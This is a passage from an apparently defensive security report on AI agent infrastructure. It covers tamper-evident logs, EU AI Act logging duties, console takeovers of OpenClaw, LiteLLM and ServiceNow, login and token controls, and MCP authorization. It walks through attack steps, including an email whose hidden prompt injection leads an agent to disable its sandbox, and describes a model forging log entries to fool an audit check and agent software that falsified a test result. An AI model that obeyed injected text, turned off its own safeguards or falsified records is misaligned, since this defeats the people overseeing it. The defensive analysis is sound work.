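Dai and colleagues then added a second record, called a ledger, outside the agent's control. It contains every message between the agent's software and its model, along with the processes the agent starts and the files it changes. A program compares the two records, treating anything missing from the agent's log as an omission and anything missing from the ledger as probably invented. On runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

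In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 genuine records. The researchers reduced these false alarms to one by adding exceptions after seeing the records. They also had a language model study the rules and try to write false entries that would pass. It failed whenever it wrote new text but succeeded all 35 times it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A one-line change to the rules then stopped all 50 further attempts.

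The ledger has to cover actions as well as messages. In one experiment, the agent's software changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the message in the ledger was false too. The ledger also separately recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. That record revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

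A ledger also gives little protection against a company that controls both records and is willing to falsify them. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the model's provider had its own copies of all 708 model calls, and these matched the ledger exactly. A customer in a dispute could ask for such copies, if the provider keeps them.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the latest hash cannot show that a company followed its rules if the company supplies all the entries itself. If it leaves out a forbidden action, the remaining entries still pass verification. Proving a violation is easier. For example, if refunds require approval, one authentic refund entry can be enough when the auditor has a complete record of approvals and the refund is not in it. To show that no unapproved refunds took place, the auditor needs an independent record that would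 include every refund, such as the bank statement.

An investigator can misidentify the cause of a payment even with a complete and accurate log. The diagnostic tools that Ahad and colleagues tested often identified the model as the cause when the actual cause was a poisoned memory.

### Who keeps the log

An append-only log helps only if the people and programs it records cannot change the rules that protect it. The gateway's account should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them. Write-once storage enforces this by blocking changes until a set date. But many such products rely on software and ordinary disks, so someone with full control of the storage system may be able to bypass the restriction.

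For the same reason, whoever administers the gateway should not also administer the log. At the shop, one manager could run the gateway and the other could set how long the log keeps its entries, and neither would have access to the other's system. An employee would then need the help of both managers to falsify old entries, and an intruder would need to take over both accounts. If the shop does not want to rely only on its two managers, the accountant can keep a copy of each day's latest hash.

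An append-only log also preserves any password or token that the software records by mistake, so the software has to remove secrets before it writes the entry. Customers' personal data is harder, because the shop may need it at first and have to erase it later. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive part of each entry and builds the chain from a hash of the contents. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted part, keeps the rest, and logs the erasure as a new entry. The chain still passes its check.

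The hash that remains after data is erased can reveal a short piece of data, such as a phone number, because someone could hash every possible number until one matched. Developers can prevent this by adding a random value to the data before hashing and erasing both together. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with a separate key, so a company can let an auditor read three of 1,000 events without revealing the rest. They caution that whether destroying keys satisfies European data protection law depends partly on what the remaining records reveal.

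### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. A shop's agent that answers customers and pays refunds would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants probably would.

| Article | Who it affects | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
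| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system in its work | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Zhang, writing in February 2026, gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the requirements on high-risk systems, but the EU has since postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

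A company that deletes all its logs after 30 days cannot meet the six-month minimum. But Article 12 concerns events relevant to finding risks and monitoring the system, which may not include the full text of every prompt. A company might therefore be able to delete prompt text early and keep a shorter record of what the system did.

Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection against tampering. A company could therefore keep the logs the Act requires and still be unable to show an outsider that nobody had changed them.

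## How do attackers take over administrative interfaces?

A protected log can help the shop work out how an intruder got into its gateway, but it doesn't keep intruders out. An intruder who reaches the console can change almost everything about the shop's agents.

| What the console manages | What an intruder can do with it |
|---|---|
| Credentials | Use the shop's accounts with its model, mail and payment services |
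| Tools | Give the intake agent the payment tool |
| Instructions | Rewrite the rules that the refund agent follows |
| Memory | Edit or copy notes directly |
| Logs | Read traces, and delete them if the console allows it |
| Users | Create an administrator account for himself and remove the managers |

With a single break-in to an administrative interface, an attacker can take control of an agent, corrupt its data, spy on its activity and lock people out. The attacker can also write a false receipt waiver directly into a refund agent's instructions, which is easier than trying to trick the agent with an emailed waiver, as an outsider would.

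The credentials are useful to an attacker even without the agents. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes LiteLLM, a gateway that connects programs to many companies' models. It holds the keys for every model provider, a database of users and spending, and the administrator's login. Anyone who copies a provider's key can run up charges on the shop's account without opening the console again.

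In each case below, the software accepted inadequate proof of permission. Sometimes this was a local address or a valid account, and in one case it was just an email address.

### Trusting requests from the same machine

Programs often relax their checks for connections from the computer they run on, known as localhost. This saves the owner of an OpenClaw gateway from having to approve her own browser. But a local address shows only which machine opened the connection, and someone elsewhere may have caused that machine to open it.

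A reverse proxy, a server that accepts connections from the internet and passes them to a program behind it, often to add encryption, can create this problem. If it runs on the same machine as the gateway, every connection it forwards appears to be local. In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, who also found the Moltbook fault, reported OpenClaw control pages that admitted strangers for this reason. Operators can prevent this by identifying the proxy in the gateway's settings, so that the gateway gets the visitor's real address from that proxy and ignores addresses supplied by anyone else.

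Keeping the gateway off the internet was not enough either. Luz (2026), in *OpenClaw Vulnerability*, describes how researchers at Oasis Security took over a gateway that accepted only local connections. The attack had four steps:

1. The gateway's owner visits a hostile website in an ordinary browser.
2. Code on the page opens a WebSocket, a type of two-way connection, to the gateway on the same computer. Browsers restrict many requests between unrelated sites, but they allow this one.
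3. The code guesses the gateway's password. The gateway exempted local connections from its limit on wrong guesses, and did not log those failures.
4. The code signs in and registers as a new device, which the gateway approves without asking the owner.

The researchers guessed hundreds of passwords a second from a browser. At 500 guesses a second, trying a list of 150,000 likely passwords takes five minutes, but trying every 12-character combination of lowercase letters and digits would take about 300 million years. Luz's statement that any website could take over an agent is therefore too broad. It holds for gateways with a guessable password, but OpenClaw also lets owners use a long random token.

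Once signed in, the page had administrator rights. It could read the configuration and logs, list the owner's connected devices and send the agent instructions. An attacker could have told the agent to search the owner's Slack messages for keys or run commands on her other computers. Oasis tested the attack from an unrelated website, and the owner would have seen no sign of it.

OpenClaw's developers rated the flaw high severity and released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours. The password or token has to be strong because OpenClaw still automatically approves direct browser connections from the gateway's own machine.

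### A page that skipped the login check

A console sends requests to many routes, which are addresses on the server that each return or change something. Some routes must work before anyone signs in, or the login page could not load. Every other route needs a check that the user has signed in, and developers can easily leave it off one of them.

OSV's *CVE-2026-44994* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's gateway did not require a valid token for the route that gives the console its initial settings when it opens in a browser. (A CVE number identifies one publicly reported flaw.) Anyone who could reach the gateway could therefore read configuration details intended for signed-in users. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.22.

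OSV rates the flaw's severity at 6.3 out of 10, reflecting a limited loss of confidentiality and no direct ability to change settings or shut anything down. The record does not list the exposed fields, so it is hard to judge how much they would help with a further attack. At the shop, a stranger could use even a list of the channels its agents read to decide where to send his next message.

A safer design requires a login on every route unless a developer has marked it as public. If someone forgets to mark a public route, the page stops working and staff report it. Here, someone forgot to protect a private route, and because the page worked normally, nobody had a reason to report it.

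### Treating every user as an administrator

Any signed-in user, even one with a read-only account, could rewrite the LiteLLM gateway's configuration because LiteLLM did not check whether the user was an administrator. In *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM*, Müller reports finding this flaw, CVE-2026-35029, in February 2026.

Several ordinary features then became ways to take over the server. For example, an administrator can set the gateway to forward certain requests to another service, and can refer to a password by name so that the server fills in the actual password. Müller used a low-privileged account to forward requests to his own server, and received the gateway's database address and the contents of a system file.

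Another setting determines which file the server displays as the console's logo. An attacker could choose a file containing keys and request the logo without logging in. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35029* (2026) adds that the attacker could attach their own code to the gateway or overwrite the console's username and password. Zenity Labs reproduced the takeover on an older version, 1.74.0, and locked out the real administrator.

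Müller reported the flaw on 26 February but got no confirmation until he asked again on 10 March. The developers released a patch on 1 April and disclosed the flaw two days later. On 7 April, requests to change the configuration began to reach Zenity's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. From February to June, the honeypots received about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administrative routes from 73 addresses, including about 1,000 to the faulty route.

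These attempts targeted decoys, so they do not show that anyone broke into a real gateway. They are also weak evidence that attackers used the missing role check, because Zenity Labs found that nearly all the requests carried either no credential or a well-known default master key, and none used a low-privilege account. LiteLLM accepts any request if its operator has not set a master key, and someone who guesses the master key is already an administrator. Zenity's claim that attackers were escalating from low-privilege accounts goes further than its data, although some of the requests used the logo trick.

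Müller found the flaw in version 1.81.12, but Zenity says that the earlier version 1.81.0 already rejected the attack. The flaw may have returned, or the two tests may have used different settings. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports that the security company Check Point advises installing version 1.83.9 or later. Updating fixes the flaw, whichever earlier versions had it, and also fixes a second flaw that let users redirect a request so that the provider's key went to an attacker's server.

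### Accepting an email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use for technical support and other internal work. Employees can reach its chatbot from services such as Slack, so ServiceNow has to match each outside message to an employee's account. In October 2025, the security company AppOmni found that some connections intended for AI agents matched messages to accounts with almost no proof of who had sent them.

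A message had to include an existing user's email address and a secret that identified the connecting program. The secret was the same for every ServiceNow customer, so anyone who learned it could use it at any company with these connections active. When a message had both, ServiceNow treated the sender as that user, without asking for a password or a second factor such as a code from the user's phone. An email address is poor proof of identity because everyone the user writes to has it.

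AppOmni considered the impersonation a fairly small risk by itself, because an attacker could write to a company's support staff as one of its administrators but could not see their replies. The agents made it far more serious because an internal chatbot function could start any active agent that the impersonated user had permission to use, even one the company had not made available in any chat channel. ServiceNow also gave customers an example agent that could create records in any table, including those for users and their roles.

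AppOmni's researcher posed as an administrator and asked this agent to create a new user with administrator rights. He then set a password through the normal forgotten-password page and signed in.

A human approval step did not stop the attacker. The agent asked for confirmation before it created each record, and it sent the request to an address the attacker could not read. He waited eight to ten seconds and sent his approval anyway, still under the administrator's name. Approval would help here only if it had to come through a channel the impersonator does not control, such as the real administrator's own signed-in session.

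AppOmni reported the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, on 23 October, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the shared secret and removing the example agent. Companies that ran the software on their own servers had to install updates themselves. AppOmni says requiring a second factor when linking accounts would have stopped the impersonation, and warns that companies may have repeated the mistake in connections they built.

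The ServiceNow flaw is serious because it lets an attacker create an administrator at another company. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no known exploitation. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, an entry in another vulnerability database, also lists none. AppOmni calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but it sells protection for ServiceNow's agents.

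### Letting an agent change its own settings

The ServiceNow attacker had to pretend to be an administrator, but if an agent can change its own gateway's settings, an attacker may only need to mislead the agent while it works for its real owner.

OpenClaw has a tool for changing its settings, which only the owner's agent can use. A guard blocked the model from changing protected settings, but before version 2026.4.20 the guard did not cover several important ones, according to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026). This flaw, CVE-2026-45001, exposed the settings for the sandbox, plugins, external tool servers, file access and how the gateway authenticates its users.

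Suppose a manager's AI assistant has this tool and she asks it to summarise a supplier's email. The email contains hidden instructions to turn off the sandbox, and the model follows them. The gateway receives a permitted tool call from the owner's own agent, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a login. The sandbox stays off even if the manager deletes the email, starts a new conversation and restarts the gateway.

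A poisoned memory has no effect until the software retrieves it, but a changed setting applies to everything the gateway does from then on, regardless of how the model responds to the change.

The developers first lengthened the list of protected settings. In version 2026.4.23 they replaced it with the short list of permitted changes described earlier, because new settings kept being left off the old list. According to OSV, an agent can now change only a few prompt and model settings and some rules about when it responds to a mention in a chat. It can no longer use this tool to change settings that affect command execution, credentials or network connections.

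OSV rates the first flaw 6.0 and the flaw behind the second repair 8.8, but the ratings use different versions of the scoring system, so they are not directly comparable. The developers describe CVE-2026-45001 as a way around a guard and stress that it did not let a stranger connect to the gateway and take it over. That is accurate, but a stranger could still influence the settings by email if the model followed the email's text. Neither advisory measures how often a model would do so, and OpenClaw's agent resisted the hostile log text in Eye Security's test.

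### How many consoles can strangers reach?

A console open to the internet gives attackers more chances to find flaws like these, and some consoles have no login. Intruder, a company that sells scans for such weaknesses, looked for them in May 2026 and reported the results in an article it contributed to The Hacker News.

Researchers used public logs of website certificates to find just over 2 million hosts with 1 million services open to the internet. These included more than 90 open installations of agent-management platforms such as n8n and Flowise, in sectors including government and finance. A visitor could read and change the workflows without signing in. One Flowise installation listed its credentials but hid their values, yet an attacker could still have used the connected tools, which already had access.

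The researchers also sent "Hello" to more than 5,200 servers that had a model available through Ollama, a program for hosting models. About 1,600 of them (31%) replied without requiring a login. Some of these offered paid models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which a stranger could have used at the server owner's expense. A server that replies does not necessarily control an agent or expose its settings, so the 31% is not an estimate of how many agent consoles are open.

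The 90 open platforms are more relevant to that question, but Intruder does not say how many it checked, so readers cannot calculate a rate. Its sample also leaves out servers that never obtained a public certificate, which may include many personal installations, and some of the open servers may have been honeypots like Zenity's. Intruder says that this software was more exposed and badly configured than any other it had investigated, but it publishes no comparable figures for other software. It explains the exposure by pointing to the source code, where its researchers found that many of the projects leave authentication off by default.

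Counts of OpenClaw gateways differ far more. The United Nations University gives a second-hand figure of 135,000 installations exposed to the internet in early 2026. Eye Security estimated more than 10,000, also in early 2026. Differences in dates, search methods and what each count included may explain some of the gap.

Both figures count every gateway that strangers could reach, whether it has a strong token and current software or no login at all. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know what share of these gateways give visitors any data or control before they sign in.

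### Shared sessions in OpenClaw 2.0

An interface that keeps strangers out may still let colleagues harm one another. This became more important in August 2026, when OpenClaw released version 2026.8.1, which it calls 2.0 and which lets several people work in the same session. OpenClaw says its own team wanted to work on tasks together and hand them over without losing what the agent already knew.

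Each session has a creator, a current owner and a list of participants. It can be shared, read-only, open to suggestions, or a draft that doesn't appear in other people's sidebars. These options look like the permissions on an online document, so a manager could reasonably assume they protect a session the same way.

OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* warns against this assumption and describes session ownership and sidebar visibility as "usability features, not security boundaries". Everyone who can operate an agent shares its authority, and by default the agent runs commands on the gateway's own machine. A trainee who cannot see a manager's draft may therefore still be able to ask the agent to read the gateway's session files.

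The shared features also affect accounts and records:

- If a manager starts a session with her personal model account, colleagues who join the session use that account too.
- The creator or an administrator can make a session public. Anyone with its address can then read past and future messages without signing in. Raw tool results stay hidden, but the agent may repeat them in a message.
- An administrator can manage every automated job on the gateway, including those that other people created.
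- When several people direct the same run, the history shows that they took part but not always which words were whose.

The last of these could hinder an investigation. If two employees were guiding the refund agent when it made a bad payment, the session might not show which of them asked for it.

OpenClaw also lets administrators assign roles that limit what each teammate's connection can do. The roles help prevent mistakes among people who trust one another, but OpenClaw calls them "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". Before version 2.0, the United Nations University had warned that OpenClaw's default mode put all conversations in one context, so people who shared an installation could see one another's history, files and keys. Version 2.0 gives teams more ways to organise their work but does not remove the need for separate gateways.

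### Who is responsible for an exposed console?

OpenClaw's developers hold operators responsible for where they deploy a gateway. According to the project's docs, its security policy does not cover public internet exposure, and anyone signed in to a gateway counts as a trusted operator. The developers also close reports that depend only on hostile users sharing one gateway, or on prompt injection that does not bypass a login, policy or sandbox.

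This position is partly reasonable. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, a gateway accepts only local connections by default and refuses others unless authentication is working. An operator who puts a gateway on the public internet has therefore changed the default, and the developers cannot know what else is on that network. They also want the software to stay simple for someone running it on a laptop for personal use.

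Most of the cases above were not the operator's mistake. The gateway in Oasis's test accepted only local connections, and Luz says it was running "exactly as documented". LiteLLM's operators were right to give some people read-only accounts, and ServiceNow's customers did not choose the secret they all shared. Operator carelessness better explains attacks that use default master keys, like those tried on Zenity's honeypots. Even there, the software could refuse to start with a key that appears in its own documentation.

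Operators also have to keep up with an average of more than two OpenClaw security advisories a day. The project had published 647 by 27 August 2026, and TechSpot dates its launch to November 2025. The developers rightly point out that this number measures disclosure and does not show how many flaws attackers could still use. But few small companies could read that many advisories and decide which settings to change, so most will depend on the defaults.

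Some safer defaults add almost no work for the owner. If software creates a random password during installation, the owner only has to save it. Sandboxing and approval prompts are more disruptive, because a sandbox may block an agent from a file it needs and an approval prompt may make it wait for its owner. OpenClaw leaves both off by default and describes its default set-up as an assistant for one trusted operator.

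That may suit an agent that works only with its owner's files. But the first example in OpenClaw's version 2.0 announcement is an assistant that watches an inbox for emails from a school. Although it has one trusted operator, anyone who knows the address can send it text. For an agent like that, the safer default is to keep the sandbox on and let the owner turn it off.

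## Which login and administrator controls from older systems apply?

The console can turn an agent's sandbox on or off, so the shop has to control who gets in and what they can change. Most of the controls it needs are older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for computers that several people share, and four apply directly to consoles and agents.

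Denying by default means nobody gets access unless a rule grants it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a store's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use and insiders may use only in an emergency. OpenClaw's developers adopted the principle when they switched to allowing only a short list of settings changes.

The rule to check every access covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use. OpenClaw's unprotected route falls under start-up because it supplied the console's initial settings. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrusted software that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier permission check, because the permission may have changed since.

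Under least privilege, each person and program has only the rights their work requires. This limits the damage from a mistake. It also makes misuse quicker to investigate, because fewer programs had the right in question.

Separation of privilege requires two keys held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. Saltzer and Schroeder write that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to open the lock. This matters for an agent that reads strangers' mail, because deception is the main danger it faces.

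### Logging in as an administrator

A manager who receives a convincing email may type her password into a fake copy of the console. A one-time code from her phone gives little protection, because the fake page can pass the code to the real console within seconds.

A passkey prevents this. When the manager registers, her device creates a pair of keys for the console's web address. It keeps the private key and gives the console the public one. Each login then has four steps:

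1. The console sends a random challenge.
2. The browser passes the challenge to her device, along with the address of the page she is visiting.
3. She unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and it signs a reply that covers the challenge and the address.
4. The console checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the address is its own.

A fake page has a different address, so an administrator's device will not produce a reply that the real console accepts. A security key is a small physical device that provides the same protection. Passkeys can also be stored on a phone or laptop. Some services copy them between a user's devices, and the account used for copying then needs equally good protection.

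*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), part of SP 800-63-4 from the US standards agency NIST, defines three levels of login. Level 1 accepts a single factor, such as a password. Level 2 requires two factors, and the system must offer a phishing-resistant option. Only level 3 requires phishing resistance, as NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* confirms. Morgan, writing for the login company WWPass, adds that level 3 needs a private key that cannot leave its device, which rules out passkeys copied between devices.

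The shop should require passkeys for its administrators rather than just offer them. If a manager can still sign in with a password and a code, an attacker can steal both with a fake sign-in page. The shop should also remove other weaker ways to sign in, including any forgotten-password page that gives direct access to an administrator's account.

### Protecting dangerous changes

Even a passkey protects only the moment of login. The browser then holds a session token, which malware on the manager's laptop may be able to copy. The console can limit the damage by asking for the passkey again before a dangerous change, such as adding an administrator or giving an agent the payment tool, so that the copied token alone isn't enough. Malware still on the laptop could wait for the manager to sign in again and alter her request, so the console should show the exact change on a second device.

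Temporary elevation removes the manager's power to make such changes until she needs it. She can normally only view the settings, and requests permission to change them for half an hour at a time. If she does this twice a week, she can change them for one hour out of 168, or 0.6% of the time. An intruder who takes over her account at another time has to request elevation, which requires the passkey and alerts the other manager.

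For the most serious changes, the shop can require one manager to propose the change and the other to approve it from her own session. The software must stop managers from approving their own proposals, and it must cancel an approval if anyone edits the proposal afterward. Saltzer and Schroeder call such a rule a prescript in their glossary, meaning one that creates an opportunity for human judgement before access. The protection depends on the second manager exercising that judgement.

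### Why the right network is not proof of identity

The shop can put its console on a management network that only administrators' devices can join. Strangers who scan the internet then can't find the login page, so they can't try default keys on it or exploit a route with no login check. Customers' mail and employees' questions reach the agents another way, so this doesn't block them.

But network location doesn't identify the person connecting, as Oasis showed by attacking a gateway through its owner's own browser.

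Zero trust is a design approach in which network location alone is not enough to get access. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published as NIST SP 800-207, sets out the approach. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022) explains that the system judges each request by the person's identity and role, the health and credentials of the device, and the sensitivity of the resource. A checkpoint in front of the resource enforces the decision. Tetrate, a company that sells networking software, adds that each decision should last only one session or even one request.

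The shop's checkpoint could let a manager view settings from any company laptop, but require the laptop to have current security updates and the manager to log in again with a passkey before changing them. This follows the 1975 rule of checking every access, but uses more information about each request. The control fails if the console also accepts connections that bypass the checkpoint.

### Identities for agents and services

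An agent can't use a fingerprint sensor, so developers often give it an API key, a long string saved in a configuration file. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an "antipattern" because a key works for whoever holds it, does not identify the holder and usually lasts a long time. The document combines existing standards. It is an unfinished draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

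The draft recommends workload identity, which gives each running program its own name and a way to prove it. When the refund agent starts, the hosting platform checks facts such as which program is running and on which machine. It then issues a short-lived credential that ties the agent's name to a private key. The platform replaces the credential before it expires, so nobody has to keep a permanent secret in a file. An intruder who controls the agent's machine may still be able to obtain new credentials as the agent.

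Two programs can use these credentials to identify each other through mutual TLS. In an ordinary secure web connection, only the server proves its identity. With mutual TLS, the refund agent and the memory store both present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. Kasselman and colleagues point out that a proxy between them often ends one connection and opens another, so the store receives the proxy's identity instead of the agent's. The agent can still prove its identity by signing the request. The signature must cover the recipient and the details of the request, and expire quickly, or someone could copy the signed message and send it again.

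The draft uses access tokens from the OAuth standard to specify what an agent may do, because identity alone does not determine this. An authorization server signs users in, decides what to allow and issues a token that records the decision. A token is therefore the kind of remembered permission check that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. A ten-minute lifetime limits how long an outdated decision can stay in effect. For sensitive records, the memory store can also check with the authorization server whether the token is still valid.

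Developers can limit which service a token works for, as well as how long it lasts. Under RFC 8707, the agent names the service it wants to reach, and the authorization server can issue a token for that service only. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* illustrates the danger of unrestricted tokens with a fake travel service that looks legitimate in search results. If an agent sends this service a token that other services accept, the fake service can use it to impersonate the agent's user on those services.

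RFC 9449 addresses the case where a thief copies a token and sends it to its intended recipient. The standard ties the token to the agent's private key (IETF, 2026). Each request carries a new signature made with that key, covering the request's address and type.

| Restriction | An intruder copies a token from the memory store's log | An agent sends a token to a fake service |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute lifetime | The token works until it expires. | The token works until it expires. |
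| One recipient | The token still works at the memory store. | The memory store rejects the token. |
| Tied to a key | The token fails without the agent's key. | The token fails without the agent's key. |

None of these restrictions stops an intruder who controls the agent's software, because he can have it request and sign whatever he wants.

### Following one request to the memory store

Suppose a trainee asks the assistant agent when a customer can receive a parcel. A design based on Kasselman and colleagues' draft would handle the request like this:

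1. The trainee signs in to the shop's authorization server with her passkey and allows the assistant to read customer notes for her.
2. The server sends a one-time code to the assistant's software through her browser.
3. The software exchanges the code for a token, proving the assistant's identity with its workload credential. It never receives her passkey.
4. The token names the trainee, the assistant, the memory store as recipient and the permission to read customer notes. It expires in ten minutes.
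5. The model writes a search for the customer's delivery notes. The surrounding software adds the token, which the model never sees.
6. The memory store checks the token's signature, recipient and expiry time. It also checks that the trainee and the assistant are both allowed to read this customer's notes.
7. If the store needs another service, it exchanges the token for a new one and does not forward the original.
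8. The store logs the trainee, the assistant and its decision. It records a hash of the token, so someone who steals the log can't use it to sign in.

If the model has no access to the token, a hostile email can't make the model reveal it. But the email could still cause the model to make a different search, and the software would attach the token to that search too.

A real session may last longer than one access token, so the software can use a refresh token to get a new one without asking the trainee to sign in again. A stolen refresh token is more useful to an attacker than one ten-minute access token, so the server should replace the refresh token after each use.

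### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Developers commonly connect agents to memory stores and other tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the revision dated 28 July 2026, includes much of this design but makes authorization optional. Its rules are for servers that agents reach over the web. A local server that exchanges text directly with the agent's software instead takes its credentials from the environment, the settings supplied when the program starts. A memory store on a laptop can therefore comply with MCP without making any of the token checks above.

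For web connections that use the authorization rules, the main requirements are:

| Control | What MCP requires |
|---|---|
| Tokens for one recipient (RFC 8707) | Clients must name the recipient, and servers must reject tokens issued for anyone else. |
| Forwarding tokens | Servers must not pass a client's token to another service. |
| Short-lived tokens | Authorization servers should issue them, but do not have to. |
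| Tokens tied to a key (RFC 9449) | The specification does not list this standard, and its tokens are not tied to a key. |

The revision of 18 June 2025 moved login and token issuing to a separate authorization server. Parecki (2025) reports that the same revision introduced the requirement to name a token's recipient. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), this protection works only when the authorization server supports RFC 8707. If the server ignores the recipient the agent names, the memory store must confirm in another way that the token was meant for it, or refuse the token.

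The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification warns that attackers can take tokens from caches and logs and make requests that look legitimate, but it does not include RFC 9449, which binds tokens to a client's key. A server that follows the specification would therefore accept a token stolen from its own log until the token expired. The shop could add key-bound tokens if it controlled the agent, the memory store and the authorization server, but it could not expect an outside MCP service to support them.

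The July revision also specifies how an agent requests more permissions. If the assistant can read notes and then needs to add one, the memory store returns the name of the extra permission required. Under Model Context Protocol, the agent then requests that permission together with its earlier ones. This saves the employee from repeated approvals, but an agent that works all afternoon may collect far more permissions than its current step needs. The shop could keep rare, dangerous permissions out of this process and issue a separate token for each use.

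In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) identifies six refinements in the revision and says none introduces a fundamentally new concept. One is that a client must not use credentials from one authorization server with another. This supports the view that companies can protect agents largely with the login systems they already have, although Tabata reports no tests of how well the revision resists attacks.

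US government guidance specifically for agents is at an earlier stage. On 5 February, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to test how existing identity practices apply to agents in companies. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project would use commercial products in NIST's laboratories and produce a practical guide. Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session scheduled for 10 November. The concept paper describes what NIST plans to study and is not yet a standard the shop can follow.

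### Which control would have stopped each takeover?

Each console takeover depended on an assumption that a fairly ordinary control would have removed.

| Assumption that failed | Control that would have stopped the attack | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A connection from the same machine comes from the owner (OpenClaw). | Passkey login, and the owner's approval for each new device | Malware can use a session that the owner has opened. |
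| People request private pages only after signing in (OpenClaw). | A login check on every route that is not marked public | A developer can mark a private route as public. |
| Any signed-in user may change the configuration (LiteLLM). | A check for the administrator role before every change | An attacker can take over an administrator's account. |
| An email address and a shared secret identify the sender (ServiceNow). | A second factor when linking a chat account to an employee | An attacker can take over a chat account that is already linked. |
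| A confirmation comes from the person it names (ServiceNow). | Approval in the real administrator's own signed-in session | The administrator may approve without reading. |
| A request from the owner's agent is what the owner wants (OpenClaw). | No permission for the agent to change security settings | The agent can misuse the tools it still has. |

### When a genuine agent has been misled

Suppose the shop adopts all of these login controls, and the refund agent then retrieves the stranger's false receipt waiver. The agent asks the payment service to pay $80. Its workload credential is valid, and it has permission to pay refunds. Its token is new, names the payment service and is tied to the agent's key. The payment service accepts the request because it correctly passes every check. The worm that Zha and Wang tested got past permission checks in the same way.

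Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens, which tie permission to the details of one transaction. If the token covers an $80 refund, an intruder who copies it can't use it to pay $800. But the details come from the model's request, so if the model was misled into requesting the wrong refund, the token authorizes that refund and protects it from later changes.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that focusing on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the whole system. They also observed that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. At the support desk, that user can be an agent acting on text written by a stranger.

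Authorization can still limit the loss. If the payment service allows the refund agent to pay at most $300 a day, a false waiver can cost no more than $300 a day until someone notices. The service can also require a receipt number and check it against the shop's order records, whatever the model has read.

### Approving by habit

The shop could instead ask a manager to approve every refund, but this works only if she reads the requests. In 2022, Uber reported that an attacker who probably bought a contractor's password had repeatedly tried to sign in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and eventually the contractor accepted one. A passkey login would have avoided this because it doesn't send approval requests that a remote attacker can trigger.

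In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users continued past about 70% of the warnings about a website's security certificate, compared with 33% for Firefox users. The difference suggests that a warning's design matters as well as habit. Many such warnings come from harmless mistakes, so people weren't necessarily wrong to continue. An agent's requests create a similar problem if nearly all of them are legitimate, because the manager learns that approving is almost always right.

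A second approver does not necessarily solve this. Suppose each approver catches 80% of bad changes when reading carefully. If they judge independently, both will miss only 4%. But if the second approves whatever the first has approved, 20% will get through.

Approval requests are easier to review when there are fewer of them. If the refund agent asks the manager to approve all 100 payments a day and each takes a minute to check, she spends an hour and 40 minutes on them. The shop could require approval only for payments that are above a limit, go to a new account or lack a receipt number. If that leaves five a day, she can check them in five minutes. The approval screen should take the amount and account directly from the payment request, because a misled model may write a misleading summary.

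Kasselman and colleagues say that a click in the agent's own window is not sufficient authorization. The authorization server should ask the employee through a separate channel, such as an app on her phone, and issue a permission tied to her answer. They acknowledge that the existing standard they recommend for this does not fit approvals in the middle of a task very well. The standard also cannot be used to check whether she read the request before pressing the button.

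### What the controls cost

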